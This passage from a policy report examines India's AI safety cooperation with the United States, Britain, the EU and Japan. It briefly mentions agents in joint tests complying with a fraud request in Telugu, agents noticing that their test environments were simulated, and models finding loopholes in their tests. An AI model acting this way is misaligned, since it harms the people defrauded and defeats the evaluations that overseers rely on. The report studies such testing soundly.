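- adoption of advanced AI in important economic sectors;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security;
- security and resilience.

Only the last group matters for AI safety. Times of Oman calls it the group on "SI security and resilience", while IANS calls it "AI security and resilience". The names differ because the State Department now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where others write AI.

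There is no public sign that the group had met by early December, but that was less than three weeks after the signing. Its published description does not mention testing models. The rest of the declaration suggests that "security" chiefly means protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from outsiders. Theft of the technologies, which include software and technical knowledge, could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

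A security group could still do useful technical work on AI within those limits. Thieves who copied a powerful model could remove its safeguards and use it as they liked. To decide which models need the most protection, someone would have to measure what they can do, and that might lead the group to evaluate models. Whether it does will depend on its terms of reference, which the governments have not made public.

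Funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent. A separate project worth up to $50 million would use AI to check cargo, beginning in Panama. These sums show current American spending priorities, and neither description includes evaluating models.

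In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the grouping but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean also wrote another essay for the think tank ORF America, *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*. The working groups are a reasonable answer to the complaint about focus if they meet.

Governments were still writing about AI safety as a subject of its own. On 10 November, five days before the San Francisco signing, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories describe the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. India's position on the declaration is unclear.

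### CAISI and India

An agreement between CAISI and an Indian body would do more for joint testing than any of the texts above. The United States signed a similar agreement with the United Kingdom in 2024, when both countries still called their centres AI Safety Institutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the two institutes agreed to jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange expert staff. The memorandum covers levels 3 to 5 of the scale.

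No such agreement between CAISI and an Indian body is publicly known. Officials may have unannounced contacts, and they could easily have met at the New Delhi summit. But a testing partnership normally needs a written arrangement, at least to settle who may see confidential results, and both governments have been quick to publicise their other AI agreements.

CAISI did feature in the American announcements in New Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, through which NIST will help develop secure standards for AI agents that can work with one another. This is close to the work on common standards that iCET had promised three years earlier, but the White House placed the initiative among measures to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and named no Indian partner. NIST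 leads the work, rather than the two countries doing it together as planned under iCET, and India's most obvious role is as a market for systems that follow the standards.

India could still gain from common rules for how agents identify themselves or handle permissions, whoever wrote the rules, because they would make it easier for Indian evaluators to test foreign products. Indian experts would have more influence over the rules if they took part early, for example by contributing cases in Indian languages. Asking to take part would be a smaller request than asking for access to unreleased models.

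Some technical work between the two countries happens outside government. The benchmark organisation MLCommons is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend its AILuminate safety tests to more languages and cultures, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. This is closer to the common benchmark promised under iCET than anything the two governments are known to have produced. It gives Indian researchers experience in writing tests, but not the official access that CAISI has.

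*U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026), from the think tanks SCSP and ORF America, suggests another starting point. It recommends that American and Indian agencies develop joint protocols for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. This would be level 2 work, and India would not need a fully constituted safety institute because its existing cybersecurity agencies could take part. The paper also calls for the two countries to outcompete "adversarial alternatives", so its proposal fits the politics of Pax Silica better than a general appeal for AI safety would.

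### Are secure supply chains a form of safety?

Helberg argues that a country cannot be secure while its opponents control what it depends on. In a talk at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he said that opponents were turning AI supply chains into "tools of political coercion" and using dependency "as a leash". If India's hospitals, banks and government offices come to rely on AI, a supplier could do a great deal of harm by cutting off processors or cloud services, even if every model works as intended.

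Supply chains also affect safety testing. Evaluators need processors to run large models, and they need to trust the equipment, because tampered hardware could undermine a test or leak its contents. A government with its own secure computing can more easily examine a model independently. On this view, India's agreements on chips and data centres help build the capacity its safety work lacks.

The argument is sound, but it covers only some of the ways AI can cause harm. Chips from a trusted factory would not have stopped the agents that complied with a fraud request in Telugu during the Network's tests. Nor would they stop a model from giving dangerous instructions or finding loopholes in its tests. Someone has to examine the model's behaviour, wherever its hardware was made.

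Critics can point out that the AI Opportunity Partnership omits the earlier promise of common standards and benchmarks. The pledge on regulation could also make officials more reluctant to propose mandatory testing. Senior officials have limited time, and trade and industry specialists will tend to attend the partnership's meetings because its main projects are minerals, factories and data centres. Calling this work "security" may also make it easier to overlook that nobody is testing models together.

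It is harder to show that supply chains displaced safety work in practice, because so little of that work had begun. Chaudhuri had already criticized iCET's record on AI eight months before Pax Silica. The record supports a narrower complaint, that the governments let an unfulfilled promise lapse when they could have assigned it to CAISI and the new Indian institute.

Six Network members have signed the San Francisco Declaration, so a country need not choose between the two. Britain also has a testing agreement with the United States. India's supply-chain commitments are compatible with a similar agreement, and the proposed group on security and resilience would be a convenient place to ask for one, since the British and American governments have both endorsed the group.

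## The UK–India Technology Security Initiative

Judging by formal arrangements, Britain is a better partner for Indian AI safety work than the United States. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates the Network, and since July 2024 the British and Indian governments have run the Technology Security Initiative (TSI), which covers AI and six other fields. The TSI's most ambitious AI project is a joint research centre, whose "establishment" the two prime ministers welcomed in October 2025. Nearly fourteen months later, there is still no public information about the centre's location, staff or cost.

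### How the initiative works

The model for the TSI was iCET, the US–India initiative. Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, stopped in London to see his British counterpart on his way home from launching iCET in Washington. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak broke protocol to join the meeting briefly, and that the British side made clear it found iCET's structure attractive.

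According to the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024), the two countries' national security advisers coordinate the initiative and choose its priorities, and their deputies review progress every six months. MeitY and Britain's technology department, DSIT, handle AI and semiconductors through an existing technology dialogue. DSIT also works with other Indian departments on telecoms, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. Critical minerals is the only area that other ministries handle entirely.

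The deputies first met in London at the end of January 2025, about six months after the launch and so roughly on schedule. Chaudhuri and colleagues expected the advisers themselves to hold a review that summer. It is unclear how many reviews have taken place since or what they concluded about AI.

High-level reviews can push a slow ministry to act, but only if senior leaders care about the result. Chaudhuri and colleagues doubted that they did, after a closed discussion with 60 officials, researchers and investors and further interviews in London and New Delhi. They found no clear strategic reason for the TSI like the one that had driven iCET, and thought civil servants were steering it without enough political backing. They also wanted stable joint funding and a firmer link with the IndiaAI Mission. That link is essential for safety work because the mission houses India's safety institute.

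### The AI promises of July 2024

The governments said in the factsheet that they would work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" and make their rules for it more compatible. They welcomed the results of the Bletchley summit and promised to make India's year as chair of GPAI a success. They did not mention the testing of advanced models or Britain's safety institute, which was then about eight months old.

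The most technical promises concerned bias, a system's unfair treatment of particular groups. The governments planned joint challenges to detect it, a platform for developing and testing remedies, and a conference. In a typical challenge, teams examine the same model or dataset and compare findings. The platform would have been a shared tool, which is level 3 on the five-step scale. This work could help both countries, since tests written elsewhere may miss caste discrimination. Participants at a New Delhi meeting in autumn 2025 raised that problem, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University.

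| Promise in July 2024 | What is publicly known by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint challenges in detecting bias | Unclear whether any took place |
| Platform for testing remedies for bias | Apparently not in place by July 2025; unclear since |
| Conference on AI bias | A general UK–India AI conference in Bengaluru, February 2025 |
| Expert report on areas for collaboration | Unclear whether the experts wrote one |
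| Links between the Alan Turing Institute and Indian institutions | Unclear what followed |
| Joint Centre for Responsible AI | Announced in October 2025 as the Joint Centre for AI |

The conference is the best documented of the smaller promises, but no programme or account of its proceedings is publicly known. The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) carries an agency report of the governments' anniversary statement, in which they called the Bengaluru event the first UK–India Conference on AI and credited it with advancing responsible AI. The speakers may have covered bias, but the conference's name suggests a broader meeting than the one in the factsheet.

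A year after the TSI's launch, the British technology trade association techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry noted in *Securing the Future* (2025) that the initiative had promised a platform. They said they "would welcome this being implemented", which suggests that the platform was not yet in use.

Neither the anniversary statement, as reported, nor the prime ministers' statement of October 2025 mentions the bias challenges, the expert report or the Turing links. This is only weak evidence that none of them went ahead, because a competition for researchers or a report for officials could easily be too small to include in a leaders' communiqué.

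The governments also promised a way to exchange views on AI policy. A Responsible and Trustworthy AI Working Group existed by July 2025, and techUK wanted to involve it in the future joint centre. In January 2026 the British government, techUK and the UK India Business Council held a roundtable with more than 50 participants from government, business, universities and philanthropy. According to techUK (2026), they discussed regulation, AI research, private investment, investor protection and the ease of doing business. This is level 2 cooperation combined with a good deal of trade policy.

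### The joint centre

The centre began as an idea among universities. When the TSI started, IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, and the universities of Oxford and Southampton were already working on recommendations. The two governments wanted to turn these into "building blocks" for a Centre for Responsible AI, with British and Indian experts from universities and companies.

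Two months later, in September 2024, researchers from both countries spent four days at Neemrana Fort Palace in India devising joint projects. Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, CeRAI, hosted the workshop with Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research network. According to the programme published by RAi UK (2025), participants were to compare the two societies, form teams around the best ideas, criticise one another's drafts and present their proposals to a panel. Their guiding question was how diverse populations in India and the UK could drive responsible AI.

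This was a sensible way to start a research partnership, and people from CeRAI and Southampton took part in both the workshop and the wider network. But the workshop was a university project, and there is no public sign that it led to the joint centre. Its question also pointed towards fairness and the social effects of AI more than dangerous capabilities.

In July 2025, techUK still described the centre as "eventual". The anniversary statement that month listed a joint centre for AI among the TSI's plans, to promote trusted innovation. On 9 October, Keir Starmer and Narendra Modi welcomed its establishment in Mumbai. Its name no longer included "Responsible", but the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025) gives its purpose as responsible and trustworthy AI in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology.

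The four fields suggest that the centre will focus more on applied research than on testing general-purpose models. It could still do important safety work, such as checking whether a medical system gives sound advice in Indian languages. Engineering biology is closer to the safety institutes' concerns, because AI tools that help design useful organisms might also help someone design harmful ones. The prime ministers did not say whether the centre would study such misuse.

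As of December 2026, no host, budget, staff or output is publicly known for the India-UK Joint Centre for AI. Its entry in the official Indian list of the visit's results (PMIndia, 2025) reads only "Establishment of the India-UK Joint Centre for AI". UKRI, Britain's public research funder, described two other projects in its account of the visit, *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*, but did not mention the centre. UKRI was therefore probably not paying for the centre at that point, but DSIT or a university could have been.

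Later official meetings revealed nothing more about the centre. When Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met India's science minister during the New Delhi summit, they reviewed a 2023 research agreement, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK’s AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026). The report does not mention the centre, though that may be because a different Indian ministry handles AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two foreign ministers were still "exploring opportunities" in AI and other fields. Later that month, India's high commissioner in London discussed AI collaboration with DSIT, according to IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026).

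The centre was more likely still at an early stage, or stalled, than operating as a small network of researchers at universities that already work together. Such a network could exist without a building or much new money. But if it wanted partners, students or data, it would have good reason to publish a contact address, and the governments would have good reason to publicise its first project.

### A telecoms centre with a budget

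The prime ministers also used the word "establishment" for a second centre, the India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre, and details of this one followed within a day. The two governments are providing £24 million over four years, according to the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025). The money will pay for applied research, shared testbeds and work on technical standards. Outlook Business' *India, UK Sign Pact to Set Up Joint Innovation Centre for Telecom* (2025) names the two officials who signed the agreement.

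| | Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Joint Centre for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | £24 million over four years | No known figure |
| Who runs it | UKRI and India's Department of Telecommunications | Not publicly known |
| Subjects | AI in telecoms networks, satellite and airborne links, cybersecurity | Responsible AI in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology |
| Companies | BT, Ericsson and Nokia plan to contribute | None known |

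The £24 million for telecoms is about ₹282 crore, according to Outlook Business. That is nearly 14 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year allocation for its Safe & Trusted AI pillar, although part of the telecoms money comes from the UK.

The telecoms centre started with firmer plans and funding than the AI centre. In the July 2024 factsheet, the governments named a British and an Indian telecoms laboratory as partners, promised a research programme that year and listed its funders. By the first anniversary, they could cite £7 million for telecoms research. For AI, they named four universities but no funder, and the anniversary statement, as reported, gives no sum. Telecoms officials also had a deadline, because they expected the technical and commercial shape of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to be settled over the next four years.

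So the TSI can turn a promise into a funded project. The telecoms centre may also produce work useful for AI safety, because its researchers will use AI to run networks and will need to know how such systems fail or can be attacked. But its published aims do not include testing general-purpose models, and it does not replace the missing AI centre.

### Four company pilots

The newest AI project under the partnership involves companies. On 3 December 2026, as Narayan began a five-day visit to India, the British government announced the winners of the UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator, a scheme that pairs British AI tools with Indian companies willing to try them. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) lists four pilots:

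- Disseqt AI will work with the financial technology company CRED on stress-testing, monitoring and governing AI agents.
- Exception will try out agents for regulated industries such as finance with Infosys.
- Vortex IQ will work with HCL on finding money that a company has earned but failed to collect.
- Network Science, also with HCL, will connect more than 100 business systems with several AI models.

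Only the Disseqt pilot is mainly about safety. Stress-testing an agent generally means giving it confusing or hostile instructions to see whether it does something it shouldn't. Monitoring records what it does in real use, and governing it means setting limits on its actions and deciding who can stop it. British officials did not say which of CRED's agents the pilot would cover, how long it would run, what it would cost or whether anyone would publish the results.

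This arguably counts as safety work because a financial company can observe an agent working with real customers and imperfect data, where a mistake may cost someone money. In the Network's third exercise, by contrast, some agents noticed that their surroundings were simulated. A company may also find combinations of ordinary errors that no institute would think to test.

techUK and its Indian partner also raised the wider issue of assurance, which means checking an AI system and giving others good reason to trust the result. They warned that companies working in both countries don't know what evidence will satisfy customers and regulators, because the two countries do not recognise each other's checks. They wanted the joint centre to help develop compatible methods. If a British company's tests prove reliable on an Indian financial service, officials would have a practical example to start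 from. Narayan had made a similar case at the February summit, saying governance, assurance and responsible use must stay central as AI spreads, according to Eastern Eye.

techUK's version of assurance has a limit, though. The two associations wanted to concentrate on "demonstrated and systemic" harms, which would suit faulty credit decisions or leaks of customer data but, like the Indian guidelines' reliance on evidence of harm, could miss newer dangers.

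The case that the pilots are trade promotion is easier to document. British officials chose "market-ready" tools through a competition they compared to *Dragons' Den*, a television show where entrepreneurs pitch to investors. All four suppliers are British and all the customers are Indian. British officials promoted the other three pilots mainly for their effects on costs, revenue and access to business data.

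The format also closely resembles what the two trade associations requested in July 2025. They called for joint accelerators, pilot projects, hackathons and events to introduce small British companies to large Indian ones, and thought more support for similar schemes could bring "export wins". The December package contained an accelerator, four pilots and a student hackathon. Officials may have had the same ideas independently, but the scheme clearly serves the interests of the associations' members.

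Trade was part of the TSI's AI work from the beginning. The factsheet lists trade missions among its AI commitments. The UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026) describes a British reception during the New Delhi summit where guests could visit a kiosk about the two countries' free trade agreement.

Disseqt has a commercial reason to build tools that catch real faults, because CRED might otherwise refuse to buy them. But both companies also have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private, and governments learn little from a method that only one customer can inspect. On present evidence, the accelerator is mainly a trade scheme with one pilot that could contribute to safety. The pilot is not joint testing by governments, since neither country's safety institute has a known part in it.

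### Contacts with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has had several contacts with Indian officials and researchers. It sent representatives to the New Delhi meeting where participants raised caste-based bias. Ravindran and the government's principal scientific adviser were among the Indian guests, as was Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY had made the meeting an official preliminary event for the AI Impact Summit. The institute also backed the summit's call for open-source testing tools.

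These contacts show that the two sides know each other and can cooperate on a limited task, but they are not a standing partnership like the one the institute agreed with Australia in May 2026. The main official texts on the TSI, from the 2024 factsheet to the December 2026 announcement of the pilots, contain no agreement between the institute and an Indian body, though one could exist outside the initiative.

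It is also unclear whether Indian researchers take part in the Alignment Project, through which the institute funds research into keeping advanced AI systems under human control. A grant to an Indian university would be a valuable link, especially if it came with computing power or advice from the institute's staff, but it would not by itself commit the Indian government to anything.

In an interview on the sidelines of a conference in Delhi on 3 December, Narayan named AI security as the partnership's third priority, after semiconductors and AI adoption. He announced no joint testing but said, "I think we can do a lot more together", according to WebIndia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to lead G20 members towards technical standards for AI guardrails, and saw the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers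 as a subject for future collaboration.

The CRED pilot is a modest place to start. Its organisers could ask the companies to share their test cases with the UK institute and the IndiaAI Mission, after removing customer data and anything that would help an attacker. Evaluators in both countries could then run the same cases on other agents, including in Indian languages, to find out whether the failures were specific to one company's system.

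## The EU–India Trade and Technology Council

In January 2026, the European Union and India agreed to expand "AI safety, testing, and evaluation" and named the European AI Office, the IndiaAI Mission and the IndiaAI Safety Institute as the bodies involved. No known Indian agreement with the United States or Britain is as specific. The EU–India Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is responsible for reviewing progress. Its ministers met in Brussels that July, but the European Commission's press release on the meeting does not mention AI safety or AI model testing.

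### Why the EU and India created the council

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Prime Minister Modi agreed to launch the TTC in April 2022. The EU's only other such council was with the United States, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) describes the aims of the two as broadly similar. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023) says the TTC was meant to deal with problems where trade, "trusted technology" and security overlap. The European Commission (2023) referred more bluntly to "challenges posed by rival governance models". It named no country but most likely meant China.

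Three Indian ministers, responsible for foreign affairs, commerce and IT, chair the council together with European commissioners. Between meetings the work falls to three groups:

- Working Group 1 covers strategic technologies, digital governance and digital connectivity.
- Working Group 2 covers green and clean energy technologies.
- Working Group 3 covers trade, investment and resilient value chains.

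Working Group 1 covers AI. It could absorb an EU–India task force on AI and discuss standards and certification for new technologies. Safety testing would fit within its scope, but the group also handles mobile networks, semiconductors, supercomputers, cloud systems, cybersecurity, digital skills and start-ups.

The council's terms of reference call for at least one meeting a year, but ministers have met only in May 2023, February 2025 and July 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* (2026). The working groups could continue between meetings, and officials reviewed their progress online in November 2023.

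### What the two sides promised on AI

The AI commitments became more specific until January 2026. Rising Kashmir reported that ministers at the first meeting agreed to coordinate within GPAI, which India was about to chair, and to explore cooperation on trustworthy AI.

The second meeting produced the fullest set of promises. In the *Joint statement on the second meeting*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission agreed to work more closely and share information on "common open research questions" about trustworthy AI. They also promised more cooperation on large language models and joint projects to develop "tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI". These were to build on existing research using supercomputers.

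The leaders made the commitment on testing at their summit in New Delhi on 27 January 2026. The strategic agenda they adopted, in the Council of the European Union's *India-EU Joint Statement* (2026), brought in the Indian safety institute for the first time. It also covers language models, multilingual datasets and AI for health care, farming and climate action.

| Commitment | Agreed | Publicly known delivery by December 2026 |
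|---|---|---|
| Coordinate within GPAI | May 2023 | Both took part in GPAI; no separate EU–India project known |
| Explore cooperation on trustworthy AI | May 2023 | A 2024 research call and one funded project with an Indian partner, whose participation has apparently ended |
| AI Office and IndiaAI Mission to exchange information on research questions | February 2025 | No dedicated meeting, budget or publication known |
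| Enhance cooperation on large language models | February 2025 | No joint model, dataset or benchmark known |
| Develop tools and frameworks for responsible AI | February 2025 | No joint tool or framework known |
| Build on joint research in high-performance computing | February 2025 | GANANA, a funded project running until March 2028 |
| Expand safety, testing and evaluation with the Indian institute | January 2026 | No joint test or working arrangement known |

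Officials could exchange research questions by email without leaving a public trace, so the third row is weak evidence of inactivity.

The July 2026 meeting did little to fill these gaps. According to the Commission's press release, *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026), the two sides agreed to explore "best practices for AI innovation, such as in healthcare". The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* listed an AI roadmap among the results, but the roadmap's contents are unclear. Testing may have been discussed, but the Commission did not list it among the main outcomes.

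### Research on robust AI

The closest thing to a joint safety project came through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which opened a competition for research on explainable and robust AI in April 2024. Explainable systems can give meaningful reasons for their answers, and robust ones keep working in conditions their designers didn't expect. Applicants were also supposed to find ways for a system to detect when it had reached its limits. This matters for safety because a medical model that flags a scan it can't read is less dangerous than one that gives a reading anyway.

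The call encouraged cooperation with Canada and India in particular, according to Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. India's Department of Science and Technology advertised it to Indian researchers as a joint call in *India EU Joint Call for Proposal* (2024). The call opened 11 months after the first TTC meeting and fits the promise made there, though its text does not mention the council. Dham told potential applicants in *Explainable & Robust AI* that the EU had set aside €15 million, or €7.5 million per project. The EU received 131 proposals and selected three, with a cut-off at the maximum score of 15.

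One project from the same group of calls, RobustifAI, has about €9 million over three years to make generative AI more reliable in systems that combine people, software and machinery. It began with 18 partners in ten EU countries, Switzerland and India. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists an Indian partner in Kanpur as "Participation ended", without a reason. Applications closed in September 2024, so the three-year project can't have finished. The partner may have withdrawn or completed a small share of the work early.

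Indian researchers should soon have a stronger position in such projects. The Kanpur organisation was one of three partners that contributed to RobustifAI without signing its grant agreement. In November 2026 the Commission and India concluded talks on associating India with Horizon Europe. India would pay into the programme, and Indian organisations could receive EU money directly and lead projects in fields including digital technology. *EU, India conclude horizon europe association negotiations* (Raj, 2026) reports that association is planned for January 2027, once both sides complete their internal procedures. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so India would have about a year of access before a successor programme begins.

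This is probably the most useful recent development for technical safety work between the two sides, although it applies to research in general. A university in Chennai or Kanpur could propose a safety benchmark with European partners without waiting for the AI Office and IndiaAI to agree on one. The project would be publicly funded research, though, and would not by itself give India a government testing team.

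### Supercomputers

The supercomputing commitment has produced a functioning partnership, GANANA, which links European centres of expertise with Indian bodies including the India Meteorological Department and C-DAC, the state computing research centre. The project runs from February 2025 to March 2028, according to CSC, a Finnish computing centre that leads its work on sharing expertise and resources. KTH, a university in Stockholm, lists the machines involved as LUMI in Finland, LEONARDO in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and AIRAWAT, an AI platform at C-DAC.

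The European Commission said at the second TTC meeting that both sides had confirmed funding for GANANA. The project had started four weeks earlier under a 2023 funding call, so ministers were supporting existing work. Even so, it is much further along than the council's other AI commitments.

GANANA's researchers work on climate, earthquakes and tsunamis, and medicine. According to CORDIS, they also adapt scientific software to run on the different machines and study how to govern and pay for a longer partnership. None of this is AI safety research, but an arrangement that lets Indian scientists use European machines could in principle serve an Indian testing team too. The January 2026 agenda would extend the cooperation to "common benchmarking standards", which probably refers to the performance of supercomputers and their software rather than to AI safety.

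The TTC has also brought engineers together to work on testing electric cars. In January 2024, Indian experts took part in training at the Commission's vehicle laboratory in Ispra, Italy, on whether cars and chargers work together and whether their electronics interfere with each other. A joint workshop on testing chargers followed in Pune. In July 2026 the two sides agreed that their first Innovation Hub would cover charging and its testing. Working Group 2 also has joint research worth about €60 million on batteries, marine litter and hydrogen. The council can evidently organise technical work when both sides name a problem and supply laboratories and money, but it has not yet done so for AI models.

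### What the AI Office could share

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, is both a regulator and a testing body. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers must generally document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, try to attack them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Office can ask for documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

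In *Looking Ahead* (2025), Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues describe the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute as having overlapping mandates. They consider four kinds of relationship between them: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The same approach would suit India, because two bodies can write tests together while keeping enforcement separate.

A technical exchange could begin with testing methods. The AI Office has run cyber-attack tests on AI agents in the Network, so its staff could show Indian evaluators how to set up such tests and check the results. Both sides also need tests in many languages. *From Strategy to Implementation* (Baum and Sharma, 2026) proposes that the EU and India jointly fund benchmarks covering European and Indian languages by linking the EU's language technology alliance with Indian programmes such as BHASHINI and AI4Bharat. Such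 benchmarks would advance the promises on both language models and testing, and could address the problems the Network had when testing in Telugu and Hindi.

Information that developers give the Office as a regulator is harder to share. The AI Act allows confidential information to be exchanged with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements, but the IndiaAI Safety Institute is not a regulator. In January 2026 the EU and India began negotiating an agreement on classified information, mainly to support security and defence cooperation. The agreement might eventually help the two sides share government findings on dangerous capabilities, but companies' trade secrets would need separate protection.

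The EU's arrangement with Singapore, an example of what the AI Office can agree to, covers exchanges of information and best practice, "joint testing and evaluations" and the development of tools, according to EU Reporter. The EU and India have now stated a similar aim in writing, but no comparable document between the AI Office and the Indian institute is publicly known.

The EU AI Office had a reason to send staff to New Delhi in February 2026. It planned two panels at the AI Impact Summit, one of them on the safety, transparency and accountability of increasingly powerful systems, according to CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit*. A public panel counts as dialogue, level 2 on the five-step scale, and is a good occasion to plan further cooperation. But a month later Baum and Sharma concluded that EU–India cooperation on AI was largely at the level of "strategic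 intent". Their brief comes from a think-tank network that Amazon supports, but they argue for less dependence on American technology, a position Amazon is unlikely to share.

### The summit and the trade agreement

At the January summit, leaders strengthened the TTC's role, calling it the "cornerstone" of their technology partnership and asking it to review progress on the agenda's economic and technology commitments. They also wanted to involve business more closely. In July, ministers promised to finish upgrading the council by the end of 2026, but the details of the upgrade were still unclear in early December.

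Talks on the free trade agreement ended in the same week as the summit, but had been separate from the TTC since it began. In the joint statement, leaders discuss the agreement in terms of trade, investment and supply chains, and leave AI to the strategic agenda. India's foreign ministry does the same in its July brief. It is unclear whether the agreement affects AI testing. A clause on software source code could do so, since many recent trade agreements restrict when governments may demand access to source code.

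According to a footnote, the agenda "creates no financial commitments" and no legally binding rights or obligations, so each project needs its own funding and a separate decision. GANANA has both, but the commitment on AI testing has no known budget and depends on India's unfinished safety institute.

### Do different rules prevent cooperation?

The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models, whereas India relies on guidelines and existing laws on information technology and data protection. *Can the EU and India build AI together?* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, argues that this difference need not be an obstacle. It recommends work on testing methods, multilingual benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision before full release. Many failures appear only when people use a system in a particular setting, so this work would be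 useful under either approach.

This may not be so easy, because tests are never entirely separate from policy. Someone has to decide which risks to measure and what result is acceptable. Baum and Sharma want Indian companies to develop and test their systems on European infrastructure, in line with EU standards, and they list "strengthening the EU's regulatory power" as a benefit. An Indian official might see that as a reason not to take part, especially since India pledged to the United States in February 2026 that it would adopt rules favouring innovation.

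India also has less legal power over developers than the EU does. The AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide information about it, while India has no equivalent law. If the Office's findings could lead to a fine, a developer might object to the Office sharing them with a foreign institute, particularly one with no clear rules on who may see them.

These limits restrict the sharing of confidential results, but they do not explain the lack of any known joint test. The AI Office works in the Network alongside institutes from countries with very different laws, including the United States and Britain. Singapore has no general AI law like the EU's, yet it agreed to joint testing with the Office. Two teams can run the same prompts on a downloadable model and compare how they graded the answers without deciding whether to fine the developer. It is more likely that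 staff and money are lacking and that ministers have given AI testing less attention than chips, charging points and research funding.

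## Japan, France, Singapore, Australia and cooperation on health AI

In July 2026, six months after agreeing with the EU to expand AI testing, India reached a less specific agreement with Japan. Its known dealings with France, Singapore and Australia contain even less about safety. India's most clearly defined arrangement covers only medicine. In September 2025 it joined the Global Regulatory Network, run by the Geneva non-profit HealthAI. The network's members want to warn one another when AI systems put patients at risk.

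### Japan

Japan and India launched their AI Cooperation Initiative in Tokyo on 29 August 2025 to develop large language models, train people and support businesses, according to Lokmat Times' *India and Japan announce AI Cooperation Initiative* (2025). The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' outline from the following January, *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative* (2026), assigns each project to a ministry or agency. Most of the projects concern data platforms, research exchanges and data centres. The governance heading has two items, neither of which involves testing a model: promoting GPAI, and working on international rules, including through the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

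Japan and India held their first AI Strategic Dialogue in Mumbai in April 2026, co-chaired by a diplomat from each foreign ministry. Officials discussed projects on AI governance, industrial uses of AI and the movement of skilled workers, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *1st Japan-India AI Strategic Dialogue* (2026). The account mentions no safety institute. The only agreement it reports is between a construction software firm and the operator of an Indian exchange for urban data, signed at a session for companies in Bengaluru the day after the dialogue.

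Safety testing became part of the relationship on 2 July 2026, when Prime Ministers Modi and Takaichi issued a joint statement on AI in New Delhi. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they emphasised the need for more cooperation on "AI model evaluation, capability assessment, guidelines, tools, and benchmarks". They also encouraged "relevant institutions" to explore working together through the Trusted AI Commons, which Ravindran's team was still preparing in June. The leaders did not say who would evaluate which models or by when, whereas the EU agreement at least names the bodies responsible.

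The two leaders were more original on access to restricted models. They recognised that the most capable models can help both defenders and attackers in cyberspace, and wanted arrangements for evaluating and releasing such models to take account of "the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". India and Japan don't want to be left out when a foreign developer lets only selected users search for software weaknesses with its best model. Japan had already offered its own technology to Asian partners because it feared foreign restrictions on software, according to *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post. Asking together may help, but the developers and their home governments would still decide who gets access.

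The same worry motivated the most tangible part of the partnership, a memorandum on developing AI that does not depend on the United States or China, which Japan's industry ministry and MeitY signed on 26 June. Japan will let the Indian side use a supercomputer at AIST, a national research institute, according to *Japan, India Sign Memorandum on AI Development* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Adnkronos.

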